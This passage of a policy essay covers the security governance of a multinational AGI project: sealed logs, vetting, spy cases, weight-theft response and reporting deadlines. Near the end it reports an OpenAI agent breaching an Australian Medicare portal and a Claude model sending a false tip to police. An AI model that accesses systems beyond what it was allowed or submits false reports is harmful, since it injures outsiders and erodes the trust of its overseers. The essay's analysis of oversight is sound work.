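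Anthropic could choose those users fairly simply, by picking the companies whose software mattered most. In a joint project, the same choice would decide which countries could repair their networks first. If American firms had the AGI nine weeks before Japanese firms, Japan would be vulnerable during those weeks to any American agency that had seen the results. The founders could instead set access levels by person rather than by country, and clear the same number of specialists from each country.

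Anthropic recommends that only trusted users get the most advanced help with biology. To decide whom to trust, a company can ask whether an applicant works for a reputable institution. However, several of the cases that worried Anthropic involved research at state institutions or in state programmes. In a joint project, a member government would probably recommend a similar laboratory in its own country, so the project would also need reviewers from other members.

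Approving each use separately suits large, unusual projects, such as a month of research on viruses, but is impractical for everyday questions, which might number in the millions each day. Applicants can also mislead reviewers. One researcher in Anthropic's biology cases was deliberately vague about a toxin and some viral proteins in progress reports.

A short list of forbidden uses would be more realistic than a complete ban on military use. A complete ban has a precedent in CERN, whose founding convention says the laboratory shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". But an AGI that improved weather forecasts, translation or ship engines would help every member's armed forces, and governments that expected a war would be reluctant to leave their most capable system out of it. The list could cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on other members and the hunting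 of peaceful dissidents. Members could have equal access to ordinary abilities and graded access to the few that make the forbidden uses easy.

### Who reads the questions?

Any of these rules requires somebody to check what members ask, and the questions may be secret. Moonshot and DeepSeek inadvertently showed this risk when they passed customers' questions to Claude. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had submitted footage of a person under surveillance, some of it from cameras outside military sites. Another was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and exposed valid passwords for a government database. The customers thought they were using Chinese models, but an American company received the material and later described it in public.

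Anthropic observes that AI providers see things that even governments cannot. An American operator of a joint project would likewise see things that the other eight founders could not. Keeping no logs would protect those founders, but the project would then be unable to detect distillation or weapons work, because both may be visible only in a pattern of questions over weeks.

A compromise is to seal the logs. A program inside the weight enclave would look for forbidden uses and encrypt each record before any person could read it. Several founders would have to combine their key shares to open a record, and each founder would keep hashes of the sealed records to detect tampering.

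A member under suspicion should not vote on opening its own records. The project could require five of the other eight founders to agree, but then four friends could protect a guilty member, and five rivals could open an innocent member's records out of curiosity. To limit such prying, the project could require the founders seeking access to name the suspected violation and a narrow period, and then show only the matching records to a small group of reviewers.

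The program that raises the alarm needs as much care as the keys. If members asked a million questions a day and it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would face 1,000 false alarms daily and would read many secrets. Combining many weak signs before raising an alarm would be better. The founders would also have to approve every change to the program, because otherwise an operator could add a rule that flagged any question about a planned devaluation.

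The United States tried a simpler form of sealed access in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. Many people did not trust two parts of one government to restrain each other. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep their calls private by forging the data that investigators needed to find the right key. A joint project could choose more independent key holders, but it would have to test whether a member could make its records unreadable in a similar way.

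Sealed logs also become more dangerous with age, since five founders that are friendly today may be hostile in ten years. The project could destroy the keys after a fixed period, perhaps two years, but it would then never solve some older cases. Members would probably still withhold some questions from the system. A navy looking for weaknesses in its own fleet could ask an open model on its own computers and accept a worse answer.

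## Who should run security when members do not trust one another?

Someone has to enforce the rules on keys, logs and access every day, and whoever does it will be well placed to break them. A joint project could give the job to the host country or to an international secretariat, a permanent staff that works for all the members. Alternatively, the members could share the important posts and hold vetoes over one another.

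| Question | Host country runs security | Secretariat runs security | Members share posts and vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets staff? | The host's security service | Each applicant's own government, though the secretariat decides whom to hire | The applicant's government and at least one other |
| Who can read the logs? | The host | The secretariat's security office | Several members acting together |
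| Who investigates a member's spy? | The host's police, even if the spy works for the host | The secretariat, until somebody has to make an arrest | A mixed team, with the host's police making arrests |
| Who can stop the system? | The host | The head of the secretariat | An agreed number of members |

A host country already has police, counterintelligence agencies and soldiers, so it could act within minutes. But the other members would have little protection if the host broke the rules. The draft treaty for Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" counts enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block any penalty against itself.

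A secretariat would have less reason to favour one member, but it would have no police and would depend on governments for money and intelligence. A powerful member could also force out its head. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year, after his successor had taken office.

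Shared guard duty can work even between open rivals. From 1947 to 1987, American, British, French and Soviet soldiers took monthly turns guarding Nazi war criminals at Spandau Prison in Berlin. The arrangement continued through the Berlin blockade and the building of the Wall. But major decisions had to be unanimous, and the Soviet Union kept refusing to release Rudolf Hess, the only prisoner left after 1966, although the other three governments were willing. A veto does little harm in a prison, where changing nothing is usually safe, but the people defending an AGI from an attack may need a decision within the hour, and a veto could block it.

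The voting rule makes a big difference to speed. Suppose each founder has a 90% chance of answering an urgent request within an hour. If the project needs the approval of six particular founders, the chance that all six answer within the hour is only 53%. If it asks all nine and needs any six, the chance that enough of them answer is 99%.

### NATO and the spy who ran security

NATO's members share secrets without a common vetting service. Each country has a national security authority that investigates its own citizens and issues clearances that the other members accept. To read a secret paper, a person needs both a clearance and a reason to see it. NATO's Office of Security inspects the national authorities, but it relies on them to judge individuals.

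In Estonia, the head of that authority was a Russian spy. Herman Simm began working for Russia's foreign intelligence service in 1995, nine years before Estonia joined NATO. He ran the authority until 2006, the year both Estonia and Russia gave him medals. Police arrested him in September 2008. Spiegel Online's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* describes a secret 141-page report in which NATO ranked him among the most damaging spies in its history. NATO believed he had handed over thousands of documents, including some about how it bought, installed and used its encryption systems.

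The number of documents is uncertain. Estonian prosecutors spoke of at least a few hundred, while Atlantic Council's *Estonia* puts the total at 386 from NATO and the EU. That total may include documents that prosecutors could not prove he had passed on.

Fuchs and Khan had also benefited from one country's trust in another's checks, but Simm ran the checks himself. NATO limits what it sends to each country, so Simm could steal only what reached Estonia. That limit could not protect the encryption systems, which many members used. A joint project would have the same weakness if all nine founders used one login system and a single official in each capital knew how it worked.

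A case from July 2026 shows how a secretariat and a host country can divide the work. NATO's security staff alerted Belgian prosecutors to a Canadian intern at the alliance's military headquarters. Belgian authorities searched her home and workplace, then detained her the next day on suspicion of spying for a country outside the alliance (Associated Press' *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters* (2026)). This was only an accusation at that stage. NATO could watch its own building but needed Belgium to search her home and arrest her, so the arrangement would have been much less reassuring if she had been suspected of working for Belgium.

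### Secretariats at the IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA holds the designs of nuclear plants, records of nuclear material and inspectors' findings from more than 180 states. Its staff must not take instructions from governments and must keep the agency's secrets even after they leave. A state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that the agency never holds a copy that could leak. The secure rooms where auditors could read a joint project's code would work in much the same way.

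States can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This lets a country keep out someone it suspects of spying, but also someone who is good at the job. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this had seriously affected its work. A joint project could allow each member a few refusals a year without giving reasons, and require evidence for any further refusals.

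The IAEA has had mixed success in keeping its information secret. Journalists regularly obtain its confidential reports, and Grossi has accused Iran of acquiring secret agency documents. In 2012 hackers published nuclear experts' contact details from an old server, though the agency said they had not obtained confidential inspection data. Members also spy on the secretariat. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States, looking for reasons to replace Mohamed ElBaradei as the agency's head, had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats.

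On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence foiled an attempt to break into the wireless network of the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for the break-in in the boot of their hired car. The OPCW was then investigating the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia was a member of the OPCW and had a seat on its executive council.

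The Dutch, with British help, stopped the operation before the officers got into the network. The officers had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands expelled them that day instead of putting them on trial. Russia called their trip routine. The OPCW had its own rules on confidential data, but the host country's intelligence service protected it. Members of a joint project would want the same help, and would need a way to get it without letting the host's agents read the project's logs.

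These cases favour a mixed arrangement. A secretariat would run daily security inside the fence, because its staff would have the least reason to favour one country. The host would guard the area outside and make arrests. The few decisions that could be disastrous for everyone, such as opening sealed logs or unlocking the weights, would require an agreed number of founders to act together. The host could still storm the building, so this arrangement needs the technical protections as well.

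### Everyday practices and their costs

A clearance that all members recognise would spare each engineer nine separate investigations. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues suggests what the most sensitive jobs would require: interviews with the applicant and referees, intensive monitoring at work and restrictions after leaving. But the government that vets an applicant might have sent that person to spy.

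Suppose South Korea's vetting catches 80% of spies sent by other countries, and a panel from two other members catches 30% of those who remain. Then 14% would get through both checks. If South Korea itself had sent the spy, its own vetting would not help, and 70% would get past the panel. The panel therefore matters most for a member's own nominees. This second check might add months to hiring, and some researchers would take another job rather than answer a foreign government's questions about their finances and family.

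Access limited by task means an engineer can open only the files needed for one piece of work, and loses access when that work is finished. If 500 engineers each made two requests a day and waited 15 minutes for each, they would lose 250 hours daily, about a day's work for 31 people. They would also make fewer discoveries by reading colleagues' code out of curiosity. The project could relax the rule for work that reveals no important secrets.

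Pairing people from different countries improves on the ordinary two-person rule, but it works less well when the two countries are allies. If the project picked two of the nine founders at random, both would belong to the Five Eyes 28% of the time. A stricter rule would always pair a Five Eyes country with one of the other four. Keeping a pair at a post day and night takes at least nine people, before allowing for holidays and illness, and many of them would spend their shifts watching somebody else work, which few talented engineers want to do for long.

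Rotating the people who guard the keys limits how long a bribed custodian is useful, but it also increases the number of people who know the procedures. If nine custodians at a time served two-year terms, 45 people would have held the job after ten years, and 36 of them would have left it. The project could reduce this problem by changing the key shares with each new custodian and rotating only a few posts at a time, which would also keep some experienced custodians in place.

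Members should also send joint teams to attack the project's defences with permission. If two teams work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same AI tools and overlook the same flaws, or if one keeps its best finding for its own government. The tests would also interrupt work for weeks and teach skilled hackers how to break in.

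### Routes for whistleblowers

None of these practices helps much if the people in charge are breaking the rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, written for a purely American project, recommends a dissent channel that must resolve concerns rather than just record them. A representative would argue an employee's case so that the employee could stay anonymous. The paper also calls for legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

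A joint project would also need to protect employees who report misconduct from their own countries. A British engineer who reported American misconduct to the German government might break Britain's Official Secrets Act, which has no public-interest defence. The treaty should therefore name a few people from different countries, outside the project's management, to whom any employee may lawfully reveal any secret. They would need clearances, a secure room, and the right to take a complaint directly to all the founders.

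When members distrust one another, a leak investigation can become a political dispute, as happened at the OPCW. In 2019, internal documents leaked that cast doubt on its findings about the attack in Douma. An investigation concluded that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations, and the director-general said that they were not whistleblowers. Russia, Syria's ally, had meanwhile invited one of them to address a meeting of Security Council members by video. People who distrusted the OPCW thought it was silencing dissent, while its defenders thought Russia was exploiting a disgruntled employee. A credible internal hearing of the doubts about Douma in 2018 might have prevented some of this dispute.

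A spy could use a whistleblower route to file false complaints and delay a training run, and a whistleblower's identity is hard to keep secret if only four people know about a problem. The project could let work continue during most inquiries but halt it if two of the outside reviewers agreed that the danger was serious.

### When the contractor's government objects

A contractor must obey the laws of the country where it operates, and can lose a lot by displeasing that country's government. Forethought names Anthropic as one company that could build the joint project's AGI. For much of 2026, Anthropic has been in a legal fight with the US Department of War, the administration's new name for the Pentagon. That case concerns the company's ordinary products, but an American contractor to a joint project would face similar pressure.

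Anthropic's contracts forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

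Anthropic brought two cases because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. *Judge*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), quotes her finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. Lin saw no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. She permanently blocked the designation, although MeriTalk notes that she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

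On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second designation, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The relevant law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to spy on, deny or disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority thought the company had lost the work for refusing a contract term, not for its political opinions.

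The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations, but they take very different views of the same dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

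If one company's restrictions can make a model a security risk, as the appeals court reasoned, then kill switches held by eight foreign governments look like a much greater one, because their purpose is to deny use of the system. An American agency could refuse to use the AGI, or press the contractor for a version without the switches. Government lawyers also told Judge Lin that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it does hardware. Japan could make the same argument about an AGI built by an American contractor.

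The case also shows the limits of this pressure. The law controls what the government buys, and it did not force Anthropic to change Claude. The company kept its restrictions and won one of its two cases. But a government has stronger tools. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* mentions the Defense Production Act, which may allow a president to compel companies to accept defence contracts, although experts disagree about its scope. The courts also took six months after Trump's order to issue the first final ruling, which would have been far too late in a dispute over control of an AGI.

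Other founders have such laws. In January 2025 Britain ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, under a law that forbade the company to reveal this. The public learned of the order only through a leak to the press.

A treaty could require every host to exempt the project from orders of this kind and to treat its buildings and files as inviolable, as Austria does for the IAEA's headquarters. A later parliament might repeal the exemption, so contractors should also have to report any government demand that affects the system to all the founders within a day. Hiring contractors from several countries would stop one government from controlling them all, but it would also mean passing over some of the best companies, because most of the best are American.

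### After a suspected theft

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists theft of the weights among the emergencies that need a detailed plan in advance. Nobody can recall copied weights, so the plan should aim to stop a theft in progress, make the stolen copy less useful and prepare for how the thief may use it. One possible plan follows.

| Time after the alarm | What the project does | Why |
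|---|---|---|
| First hour | Cuts the enclave's outbound link, leaves the machines switched on and alerts every founder | More data cannot leave by that route, and evidence in the machines' memory survives |
| Hours 2 to 6 | Counts every drive, checks how much data went out and suspends suspect accounts | Investigators learn how much the thief could have taken |
| Hours 6 to 24 | Replaces logins and signing keys, and removes suspects' compatriots from the inquiry | The thief cannot return easily or steer the investigation |
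| Days 2 to 7 | Restarts the AGI on clean machines, changes the encryption key and warns owners of vulnerable systems | Members regain a system they can trust |
| Weeks 2 to 4 | Looks for the stolen model in use and repairs flaws that it could find | The thief has fewer targets |
| Months 2 to 6 | Rebuilds suspect hardware, vets staff again and votes on penalties | The same route does not work twice |
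| Months 6 to 12 | Publishes an inquiry and reviews how much of an advantage the copy still gives | Members can decide which emergency measures to end |

Acting quickly matters most if the data is leaving through a slow connection. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief could take less than a gigabyte in a day, or 0.04% of a two-terabyte model. After a month, the thief would have 1.3%, still too little to run the model. If a drive is missing, the project should assume the thief has everything.

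The founders can still defeat a thief who took an encrypted copy but no key. They would unlock their own copy, encrypt it with a new key and destroy their shares of the old key. Once four of them had destroyed their shares, the stolen file would stay locked. The project would also have to erase any old key left on a server inside the enclave.

If the thief can run the model, some founders will want to switch off their own AGI. A short shutdown is sensible because the thief may have altered it, but a long one would leave the thief with the only working copy. The project should instead use its AGI to find and fix weaknesses in banks, hospitals and power grids before the thief can use the stolen copy to find them. Members would also need to replace any passwords or confidential plans that the model might have learned in training.

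A state with its own chips could run the stolen model in secret. Other thieves would have to rent chips, so the project could ask cloud companies to look for large new customers with unusual workloads. It could also query suspicious AI services and compare their answers with its own model's, although this would not easily distinguish a stolen copy from a model distilled from the project's.

After several months, the leaders will probably feel pressure to rush out a stronger successor to regain their lead. Rushing would be dangerous if they skipped safety tests, and it may be unnecessary, since the copy loses value as other developers catch up.

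The hardest decision is whether to accuse a member. The best evidence may come from another member's spies, who will not want to reveal how they got it. After the OPCW operation, the Dutch published the Russians' passports, photographs of their equipment and a taxi receipt for a trip from near their Moscow base to the airport. Such evidence persuades people because outsiders can examine it. The founders should agree in advance on a panel that can see secret evidence and on the standard of proof for suspending a member's access.

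### Deadlines for reporting

When an operator decides for itself when to report a security incident, a government can go months without knowing about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but Australia's government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

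In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between detection and reporting. Detecting the tip sooner would have required regular searches of the logs.

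Nobody stole weights in either case, and the victims were outsiders rather than partners. But members of a joint project would have even more reason to be angry about a months-long delay, because a thief could be running the stolen AGI within days. Existing rules are too slow for this. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

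A joint project could commit to telling every founder within an hour that it suspects a serious incident, within a day what the thief might have taken, and within a month how the break-in worked. It would warn affected outsiders within three days. An hour is realistic for a short alert. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes CRITIC, a system the United States created in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

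There are good reasons not to tell everyone everything at once. Early reports are often wrong, a false accusation could break up the project, and details of an unfixed flaw would help other attackers. If the thief works for a member, notifying all nine founders would also warn the thief, who could then destroy the evidence. The Dutch expelled the four Russians on the day they caught them but did not tell the public until nearly six months later, which gave investigators time to study the captured equipment.

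These reasons justify delaying the details, but not the alert itself. The reporting deadline should be counted from when somebody first suspects a serious incident, because an operator could otherwise delay the alert by putting off confirmation. If an early alert might warn a suspect, the secretariat could ask a small panel from at least three countries to approve a delay of up to 72 hours. The secretariat could then publish the number of these delays each year. Staff who report promptly should not lose their jobs over an honest mistake, or they will learn to check the logs less carefully.
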